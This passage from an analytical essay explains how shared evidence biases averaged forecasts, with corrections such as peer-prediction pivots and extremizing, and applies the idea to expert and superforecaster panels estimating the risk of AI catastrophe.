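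| Heads in her own ten flips | Number of judges | Estimate | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 57.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 55% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 60% | 65% |
| 6 | 1 | 65% | 67.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 72.5% |

The estimates average 60% and the peer predictions 65%. The simplest correction, the minimal pivot, moves the average estimate by the size of the gap:

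minimal pivot = 2 × average estimate − average peer prediction

Here it gives 55%, against a full-information estimate of about 52%.

If the person combining the estimates also knows ω, the weight each judge puts on her own flips, she can recover the shared and unshared parts separately. When every judge has flips of her own:

average estimate = (1−ω)·s + ω·t̄

average peer prediction = (1−ω)·s + ω × average estimate

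With ω at 0.5, the second equation gives a shared signal s of 70%, and the first then gives an average unshared signal t̄ of 50%. Weighting these by the ten shared and hundred unshared flips behind them gives 51.8%, which is exactly the full-information estimate. In a large crowd the shared flips hardly matter, and Rilling gives a simpler formula for the full pivot, in which p is the share of judges who have unshared evidence:

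full pivot = average estimate + (average estimate − average peer prediction)/(pω)

This gives 50% in the example. But the person combining the estimates rarely knows p or ω, and a bad guess can cause a large error. If she guessed that pω was 0.1 instead of 0.5, she would get 10%.

Pivoting also reduces the common knowledge effect. The next table shows how many percentage points one more head adds to the group's estimate. It includes the neutral pivot, which moves the average by twice the gap.

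| Rule | One more head in the shared flips | One more head in one judge's own flips |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimal pivot | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Neutral pivot | 0 | 1.0 |
| Full information | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The minimal pivot cuts the influence of a shared head from ten times that of an unshared head to about three times. The neutral pivot gets closer to the right answer in this case, but it gives the shared flips no weight.

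### How far to move

Rilling proposed the neutral pivot because the minimal one is usually too cautious:

neutral pivot = 3 × average estimate − 2 × average peer prediction

If ψ is the number of gaps by which the average moves, Rilling's algebra for large crowds gives an expected error of:

remaining error = (1−pω)(1−ψpω)(s−θ)

The minimal pivot, with ψ at 1, therefore removes a fraction pω of the average's error. It removes the smallest fraction when the common knowledge effect is strongest. For example, if only one judge in five has flips of her own and she gives them half the weight, pω is 0.1, so the minimal pivot removes a tenth of the error and the neutral pivot removes a fifth.

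A larger ψ would do better in that crowd but could overshoot in a better informed one. The correction never increases the expected error as long as 1−ψpω stays between −1 and 1, and 2 is the largest ψ that guarantees this for every possible crowd. Rilling also calculates that the neutral pivot beats the minimal one in 94% of cases and falls short of the full correction in 85%. These percentages assume that p and ω are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. That assumption is a convenient way to represent ignorance and is not based on findings about real panels.

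When the pieces of evidence concern different things, the correction needed can be much larger. In Satopää's example, each expert expects the other to report only the shared piece, because the other's unshared piece is equally likely to be negative or positive. If the shared piece is 4 and each unshared piece is −1, both experts report 3 and predict 4. The minimal pivot subtracts the gap of 1 between report and prediction, giving the correct answer of 2. It is also correct in the other two cases, where it gives 4 and 5. But with ten such experts, the average includes only a tenth of each unshared piece, so the correction would have to be nine times the gap.

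### Weighting and selecting forecasters

Palley and Satopää use peer predictions differently in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*. They weight the forecasters, choosing the weights partly so that the weighted average of the peer predictions is close to the group's actual average estimate. In the coin example, the judge with three heads predicted 60%, which was the group's actual average, and her own estimate of 50% was correct. The judge with eight heads predicted 72.5%, and that judge's own estimate was 25 points too high. Each peer prediction in the table equals 35% plus half of that judge's estimate, so any weights that make the peer predictions average 60% will also make the estimates average 50%.

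The method assumes that people who predict their colleagues well also have good evidence. That holds for these judges, who differ only in the flips they saw. On a real panel, someone might predict her colleagues well because she knows them well, even if her evidence is poor.

Peker proposed a third way to use the same answers, the surprising overshoot method. It compares the number of estimates above the group's average with the number of peer predictions above it. In the coin example, only three of the ten estimates are above 60%, but eight of the ten peer predictions are. This suggests that the average is too high, so the method selects the estimate with eight others above it, which is 50%.

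This correction works here because a judge in this model predicts that her colleagues will average more than 60% only if her own estimate is above the true rate. It assumes that somebody in the group has given roughly the right answer. Its result always lies within the range of the estimates, so it can't produce an impossible probability, but it can hardly change the group's estimate if everyone has given nearly the same answer.

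### How much error they removed

Rilling compared these methods on twelve data sets. They include Palley and Soll's coin experiments, with 120 trials, and their grocery experiment, in which 49 people estimated the prices of ten pictured sets of groceries. The others cover the calories in pictured food, college basketball games and true-or-false trivia at five levels of difficulty. The next table, calculated from Rilling's results for nine of the twelve, shows how much each method reduced the typical error compared with the simple average.

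| Task | Minimal pivot | Peer-prediction weights | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has her own flips | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, some people have their own flips | 16% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Coins, some people share the same extra flips | 8% | 7% | 13% | 8% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| Calories | 5% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
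| Basketball, round of 16 | 2% | 3% | slightly worse | 3% |
| Trivia, first level | 14% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Trivia, fifth level | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

In Palley and Soll's own experiments, the minimal pivot cut the typical error from 7.5 percentage points to 5.3 when everyone had their own flips, and from 12.8 to 10.7 when only some people did. In the latter case, the neutral pivot cut the error further, to 9.4. The neutral pivot had the smallest error in eight of the twelve data sets and beat the simple average in all twelve. Its advantage over the simple average was significant in ten, though by a lenient standard (p below 0.1).

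In the third row's experiment, some people had extra flips, but they had all seen the same ones, so they shared any error in those flips. Neither pivot did significantly better than the average. A panel would be in a similar position if half its members had read the same confidential report.

The basketball results are less disappointing than they look, because much of the error was probably luck that no correction could remove. The average forecasts had typical errors of about 43 or 44 points. Even a forecaster who correctly gives a team a 70% chance of winning has a typical error of 46 points, because the team either wins or loses.

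Rilling also used the true answers to calculate which step size, ψ, would have worked best in each data set. The best ψ was above 2 in nine of the twelve data sets and above 5 in six. It was highest for groceries, at 7.8, which would have reduced the error by 31% instead of 13%. This supports the argument that the usual pivots are too short, but nobody could have known the best ψ in advance. On trivia, a large ψ might also help for reasons unrelated to shared evidence, because the true answer is always 0 or 1 and any correction that moves an overly cautious estimate towards the correct end reduces the error.

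### When peer predictions mislead

All of these methods depend on people answering the second question carefully. If everyone repeats her own estimate, the gap is zero and pivoting does nothing. It's worse if people put 50% because they have no idea what their colleagues think. Suppose a group's estimates average 20%, half its members predict 20% and the other half put 50%. The peer predictions average 35%, and the minimal pivot moves the group's estimate to 5%. That looks like a reasonable forecast, but the entire correction came from people who were guessing. Even in Palley and Soll's coin experiments, where everyone knew what kind of evidence the others had, both the estimates and the peer predictions were closer to 50% than the flips justified.

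Random mistakes are also a problem in small groups, because pivoting multiplies them. If people are typically off by 10 points in each answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, they add about 4.5 points of error to the average of five estimates, 10 to the minimal pivot and 16 to the neutral pivot. With a hundred people, the figures are 1, 2.2 and 3.6. When Rilling drew smaller groups from the same data, the neutral pivot did poorly with about five judges but improved quickly as groups grew.

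A pivot can also give an impossible answer. If a group's estimates average 5% and its peer predictions average 12%, the minimal pivot is 2 × 5 − 12, or −2%, and the neutral pivot is −9%. This couldn't happen if the group fitted Palley and Soll's model, because the minimal pivot would lie between the shared signal and the average unshared one. A negative answer therefore means that the forecasters misjudged their colleagues or that the model doesn't fit them for some other reason.

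Rilling replaced any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This does little harm to an average score over hundreds of trivia questions, but a group that reports 0% on a single question is claiming that the event cannot happen. Pivoting can also be done on log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which can take any value. The same two averages then give 2%. But this is a different correction, and Rilling's proof that pivoting does no harm doesn't apply to it.

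### Extremizing

Extremizing, which moves an average forecast further from its starting value (usually 50%), needs no peer predictions. This is usually done by multiplying the log odds by a number greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. Suppose the probability of an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters each have unrelated evidence that raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Doubling the log odds of their average gives the same result. But if they had both read the same evidence, their average of 80% would already be right.

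Much of the support for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in prediction markets or to give probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. The forecasts covered 261 events over two seasons, and in both seasons market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. The team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave older forecasts less weight, gave people with better records more weight and recalibrated the result. Recalibrating means adjusting probabilities to match how often such events actually happen, which amounts to extremizing if the average forecast has been too moderate. Because the researchers made all three changes, the comparison doesn't show how much the recalibration contributed.

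A tournament also has a long list of past forecasts with known outcomes, which a panel with a single question lacks. Organisers can use this list to estimate how far to extremize. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* points out that performance on questions with known outcomes may not be relevant to the question that matters.

If the shared evidence is misleading, extremizing makes the error larger. In the coin example, doubling the log odds moves the average from 60% to 69%, while pivoting moves it down, which is the right direction.

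The starting value matters too, as it did for Satopää's two doctors. Suppose a kind of event normally happens 2% of the time, and forecasters who have each seen some worrying evidence say 10% on average. Doubling the log odds lowers this to 1.2%, because 10% is below 50%. But the evidence raised their estimates, so more evidence of the same kind should raise them further. Doubling the distance from 2% on the log-odds scale instead gives 38%. Peer predictions could help here too, because they could be used to estimate the starting value.

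### Rewarding the group's accuracy

Forecasters could also make the correction themselves. Peker tested this by paying people according to the accuracy of their group's average instead of their own estimate. In theory, people who understand the problem should then give their own evidence extra weight. If all ten coin judges had this incentive, each should give her own flips 91% of the weight instead of 50%. The average would then equal the full-information estimate.

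In the first experiment, 321 students living in the United States predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each student had seen ten shared flips and ten private ones. Some were paid for their own accuracy. The others belonged to groups of five, ten or thirty in which the other members were computer programs that repeated the shared result. For example, if the shared flips showed six heads and a student's private flips showed seven, her honest estimate would be 65. In a group of five, she should say 85 to bring the group's average to 65, because the four programs would all say 60.

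Students in groups of five moved their predictions an average of 4.5 points further towards their own evidence than students paid for their own accuracy. The extra shift was 6.5 points in groups of ten and 3.8 in groups of thirty, but the differences among the three group sizes were not significant. Most people who exaggerated did so by less than they should have, and only a few did so consistently.

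The second experiment put one person with her own flips in a group with nine people who had seen only the shared ones. She exaggerated by 3.4 points on average. Peker also tried a single-prize contest among ten people who all had their own flips, because earlier theory suggested that contestants would exaggerate to avoid ties. With only ten contestants, they didn't exaggerate.

These results show that people respond to the incentive, but the shifts were too small to help the groups much. In a group of ten, a member who moves her prediction by 6.5 points moves the average by 0.65. In some of the tasks, even a perfect response couldn't have corrected the average. For example, if the shared flips showed three heads and a student's own showed six, she would have had to predict 180 heads in 100 flips.

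To exaggerate by the right amount, forecasters also need to know how many of their colleagues have unshared evidence and how good that evidence is. The students knew this, but members of most panels don't. Once people exaggerate, their individual forecasts no longer show what they believe, which is a problem if anyone wants to publish or score them.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

Another approach is to keep forecasters from sharing more information than they already do. On the website Estimize, members of the public forecast companies' earnings. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang (2020) tracked how much public information users viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate.

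Shared information can make each judge more accurate and the group's average less accurate, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a hundred judges each estimate a fair coin's chance of heads after watching ten flips that nobody else sees. Each estimate is typically off by about 16 percentage points, but their average is off by only 1.6. If they all then watch the same ten extra flips, each judge's typical error falls to 11 points, while the average's rises to about 8.

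People who look up more information may differ in other ways from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what users could see for randomly chosen stocks. These confirmed that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. According to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, the data came from 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements. The Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see each other's estimates, and 57% of the time when they could. Persuaded by this, Estimize began hiding other users' estimates in November 2015.

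The result measures how often the crowd beat Wall Street, not how much smaller its errors were. Hiding estimates also doesn't correct for evidence that users find elsewhere, such as a company's announcements. But unlike pivoting or extremizing, it doesn't require anyone to work out how much of the evidence is shared, and a panel can do it by collecting everyone's estimates before showing any of them.

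## Panels that have estimated the risk of AI catastrophe

Since 2022, several large panels have estimated the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Their members have read many of the same published arguments, and a few may know things the others don't, so these panels are good places to look for the common knowledge effect. However, they define catastrophe differently, which alone can change their estimates a great deal. In a public survey that accompanied the first panel, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

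### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. As its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains, the tournament brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The 169 participants were split about evenly between the two groups.

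The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, says the organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate predictions. An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute reported the median of each group's final answers.

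| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

Months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. According to the tournament's report, the most pressing practical question for future work is why each group was so unmoved by the other's estimates. If the groups had disagreed mainly because they had read different things, and had believed what they told each other, the gap should have narrowed. So unshared evidence probably explains only a small part of the gap. But the medians could still be missing evidence that nobody brought up, and we couldn't detect that from the gap between the groups.

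The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement that has long taken extinction risks seriously (42% against 9%, according to the report). It's a reasonable guess that many of these experts already knew the same arguments before they joined the panel. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

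### How well they forecast AI progress

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are now mostly of historical interest. One advantage they have over newer estimates is that some of the participants' other forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 38 of those forecasts with events up to mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

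Both groups had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities the groups had assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
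| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

We'd expect errors in the same direction if people started from the same misleading evidence, like the ten coin judges who all saw seven heads. Benchmark scores were public, and most participants probably drew on the same past trends. But the four outcomes are closely related, so one mistaken view about language models could explain the errors on all four. A shared habit of caution could also produce such errors, even among people who had no evidence in common.

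These results don't show which group to trust about catastrophe. A later analysis of the tournament found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their long-term beliefs.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

In 2023 the institute tried a more concentrated form of discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a collaboration between 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. For eight weeks both groups read background material, questioned each other and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

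Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that left the world's population below a million, or its annual output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues wisely reported the groups separately, because a combined figure would depend heavily on the averaging method. A plain average of the two final medians is about 10%, but averaging them on the log-odds scale gives 1.7%.

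One of the most useful questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the sceptical and concerned groups. The groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, but differed more about what would happen later in the century and about how much evidence anyone needs before taking a claim of AI catastrophe seriously. Sceptics considered extinction the extraordinary claim, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary to assume that humans would stay in control of something much smarter than themselves.

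The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe in that time. For a broader set of severe harms over the same period, including very low wellbeing as well as mass death, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

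The journalist Matthews concluded that access to information couldn't explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure to new information and opposing views would have changed people's minds. I think this is mostly right about the gap between the two groups, but it goes too far if it means that everyone ended up with the same evidence.

This collaboration relied mainly on published material and argument, so it probably excluded any confidential findings. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, describes the project as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

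### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks far more people and has them answer alone. Its surveys of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to its *FAQ*, cover both timelines and catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents didn't see each other's answers or reasons, and the wording of the question about extinction varied between them.

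| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Many respondents evidently didn't have a settled probability in mind. The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so someone quoting a single estimate from this survey could choose a figure as low as 5% or as high as 19%.

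People who answer a survey alone can still rely on the same evidence. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. The obvious explanation is that everyone had seen the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys, though the surveys didn't test this.

### LEAP

The institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started in June 2025 and answers a new set of questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three rounds, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. They write down their reasons but don't discuss them in teams,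 because debate in the 2022 tournament had generally failed to resolve disagreements. The institute mostly reports medians, and weights the experts' answers to match the wider group it invited.

The early rounds asked about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects on society. In one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress, and on average they expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The report first called this a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which covered timelines and AI's overall impact.

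The ninth round, in May and June 2026, did include a question about catastrophe. The question used almost the same definition as the 2022 tournament, but required separate estimates for different rates of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
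| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 23% cannot be used to turn the table into a single overall probability, because it is a prediction about other panellists' opinions.

### A panel that exchanged its reasons

LEAP's members work separately, but members of a large panel can also share their reasoning in writing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They estimated that, if nobody took extra precautions, dangerous AI capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing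 catastrophic harm within five years, the highest figure among the five most severe risks.

That figure is much higher than LEAP's because the event is much less extreme. Either a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic harm. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 15%, which is not far from the Delphi panel's figure.

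Saeri and colleagues report means, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The interval measures uncertainty about the mean, and individual experts may have disagreed far more widely. Their paper also gives a single figure for the 2022 tournament, saying that forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at roughly 3%. That was the experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

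### Who held which evidence

Stasser and Titus gave each group member a known set of facts. None of these panels did, so we have to work out what information the members had in common from each panel's membership and methods. Some of this is documented, and we have to infer the rest.

| Evidence | Who could have it | What is documented | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published arguments about AI risk | Anyone | Participants in the 2023 collaboration studied them together | Most risk specialists already knew the main ones |
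| Benchmark results | Anyone | LEAP shows every panellist the same figures | Other panels relied on similar trends |
| System cards and company announcements | Anyone | LEAP panellists cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model | Many who didn't cite it knew about it |
| Unpublished laboratory findings | Company staff and some outside evaluators | A few members of LEAP and the Delphi panel worked at leading AI companies | Some of them knew relevant results |
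| Undisclosed security incidents | The companies and officials involved | The Delphi panel included government staff | Some had seen confidential reports |
| Specialist knowledge of biology or institutions | People in those fields | The panels recruited from several professions | Much of it never reached the other members |

System cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and risks, are public, but some panellists may not have read them. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the oldest arguments in the field, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The figure could be even lower among AI experts generally, because people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

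The clearest case of shared evidence is the background that LEAP gives its panellists. Before forecasting how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist, they all saw an estimate that the current figure was 2%. A newer version of the study behind that estimate gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. We don't know how far the old figure affected the median forecast of 18% for 2030, but any error it caused would have affected everyone who relied on it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that common background makes forecasts less independent.

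Twenty of LEAP's 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nine of the 272 Delphi experts worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions members from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. These experts didn't necessarily know any secrets relevant to catastrophe. Any who did may have been unable to include them in their written reasons, but the secrets could still have influenced their estimates.

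The evidence on how much these insiders changed LEAP's results is indirect. People from the top AI companies were 8% of respondents in the first round, and weighting that raised their share to 16% made little difference to the medians. The four professional groups also gave similar forecasts. Perhaps the insiders knew little that would have changed those forecasts. But a median can easily fail to reflect a small group's views, the weighting also changed several other things, and none of the first three rounds included a question about catastrophe.

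In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's team explained that it usually studies particular risks in separate projects so that it can draw on people who know in detail how the harm might happen. This should bring out more of what specialists know about biological weapons, for example, although a group made up entirely of specialists will also have read more of the same material.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect

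No known study has measured the common knowledge effect in a panel estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration recorded participants' arguments and how their estimates changed, but these records don't show what each participant knew beforehand.

LEAP would be a good place to test for the common knowledge effect. It should produce around 200 questions, at five or six a month for at least three years, and the institute decides what background the panellists see. The institute has already tested different default settings in its forecasting tool. It could show a piece of evidence to the whole panel for some questions and to a random third for others, then compare how far the evidence moved the panel's answer in each case. The test would work even for questions about catastrophe, but it couldn't include real laboratory secrets, and some panellists would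 already know any public fact that the institute tried to withhold.

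## What the effect does to a single probability of AI catastrophe

Suppose three panellists have read the same evidence about AI, which implies a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, and each fact triples the odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, so all three panellists report 25%. The panel will report 25% too, whether it uses the mean, the median or any other average. But someone who knew all three facts would triple the odds three times, to 27 to 9, and report 75%.

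Each panellist has weighed their own evidence correctly, and they all give the same probability. A reader could not tell from their answers that the panel's combined evidence supports a probability three times as high.

### Adding up the evidence

Log odds simplify this calculation, because multiplying the odds becomes adding to the log odds. If S is the log odds that the shared evidence justifies, and U_i is what panellist i's own evidence adds, then:

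report of panellist i = S + U_i

average report = S + (U_1 + … + U_N)/N

full-information estimate = S + U_1 + … + U_N

In the example, S is −2.2 and each U is 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The average is −1.1 and the full-information estimate is 1.1, or 25% and 75% as probabilities. The average includes the shared evidence once, as it should, but only 1/N of each panellist's own evidence. Every case in the table starts from the same shared 10%.

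| What the panellists' own evidence does to the odds | Reports | Average of log odds | Median | Full-information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact triples them | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Each fact cuts them to a third | 3.6%, 3.6%, 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| One fact triples them, one cuts them to a third, one changes nothing | 25%, 3.6%, 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One fact multiplies them by 27, and the other panellists know nothing extra | 75%, 10%, 10% | 25% | 10% | 75% |

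The panel's estimate stays too close to the 10% that the shared evidence supports, so it is too low when all the private facts are alarming and too high when they are all reassuring. An employee of an AI company might know about an unpublished test in which a model behaved alarmingly, or about an unpublished safeguard that works better than outsiders expect. The common knowledge effect is therefore no reason in itself to think that panels underestimate or overestimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

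If only one of three panellists has important private evidence, averaging their log odds keeps a third of its effect. The median, which the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports, keeps none of it, though it stops a few extreme answers from distorting the result.

These sums assume that the private facts are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether a catastrophe was coming, learning one fact wouldn't help us guess the others. If the three panellists had all heard about the same secret test from different colleagues, the odds should triple only once, and 25% would be right. The general rule in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is to average forecasts if their evidence overlaps heavily, and to do something closer to adding if it doesn't. If ten panellists each held an independent fact that tripled the odds, adding would give 99.98%. A result like that should mainly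 make us doubt that the ten facts are really independent and that strong.

Much real evidence partly overlaps. In an example from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two experts each see a different flip of the same coin, whose rate of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. An expert who sees heads should estimate that rate at 67%, and someone who sees both flips come up heads should estimate 75%. Averaging the two experts' estimates gives 67%, which is too low. Adding their evidence on the log-odds scale gives 80%, which is too high because the second flip partly repeats what the first one showed about the coin.

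As with extremizing, the combined probability depends on what the members believed before they saw their evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, considers two hypothetical experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. For experts who disagree about the same evidence, he suggests logarithmic pooling, which for two ordinary probabilities amounts to averaging the log odds and gives 17%. For experts with independent evidence and no doubts about it, he combines the two answers into 4.2%. That calculation assumes the experts started at 50%, so both answers count as evidence against a catastrophe. If they had started at 10%, the same answers would count as evidence for one and would combine to 28%.

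*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) solves a version of this problem exactly. But it assumes the person combining the forecasts knows how much shared and private evidence each expert has, which nobody knows for a panel on AI catastrophe.

### When everyone is wrong together

The examples so far assume that the shared evidence is sound. Suppose the 10% depends on a published argument that tripled everyone's odds, and that the argument contains a mistake nobody has noticed. Without the argument, the shared evidence would justify only 3.6%. Each panellist should then report 10% instead of 25%, and the full-information estimate should be 50% instead of 75%. The panellists wouldn't correct this error by sharing their private facts, because all three of their estimates contain it.

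The mistaken argument could just as easily be reassuring. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 35% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. If that claim is wrong, the experts who rely on it will all be too optimistic.

Agreement is good evidence when people have reached the same answer from different information, but their answers look the same when they have all relied on one argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation about AI risk. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known less about the subject moved further. Because the increase came from one event, it would be no better supported if twice as many people had attended.

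Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If N forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, this effective number of forecasters is:

N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. A positive correlation ρ between each pair of errors raises this to σ²(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N. The effective number is the number of independent forecasters whose average would have that variance.

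| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation ρ between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging a hundred or even a thousand forecasters is about as informative as averaging two independent ones, because the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1/ρ.

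The effective number measures how much information the panel's average contains, which can be much less than its members have between them. If a hundred judges each see ten shared coin flips and ten of their own, ρ is 0.5 and their average is about as accurate as the average of two independent judges. But together they have seen 1,010 different flips, about fifty times as many as any one judge.

Researchers can measure ρ if they have many questions with known answers, and several recent papers have done this for language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation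 of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, including when all ten agree.

These values describe language models, and the correlation among human experts on AI risk could be higher or lower. Nobody can measure it for catastrophe, because that question has no known answer. But even a low correlation would matter for a large panel. If ρ were 0.1, the 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. The published interval around their mean would then need to be about five times as wide to serve as a margin of error around the right answer.

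### Whether the laboratory result carries over

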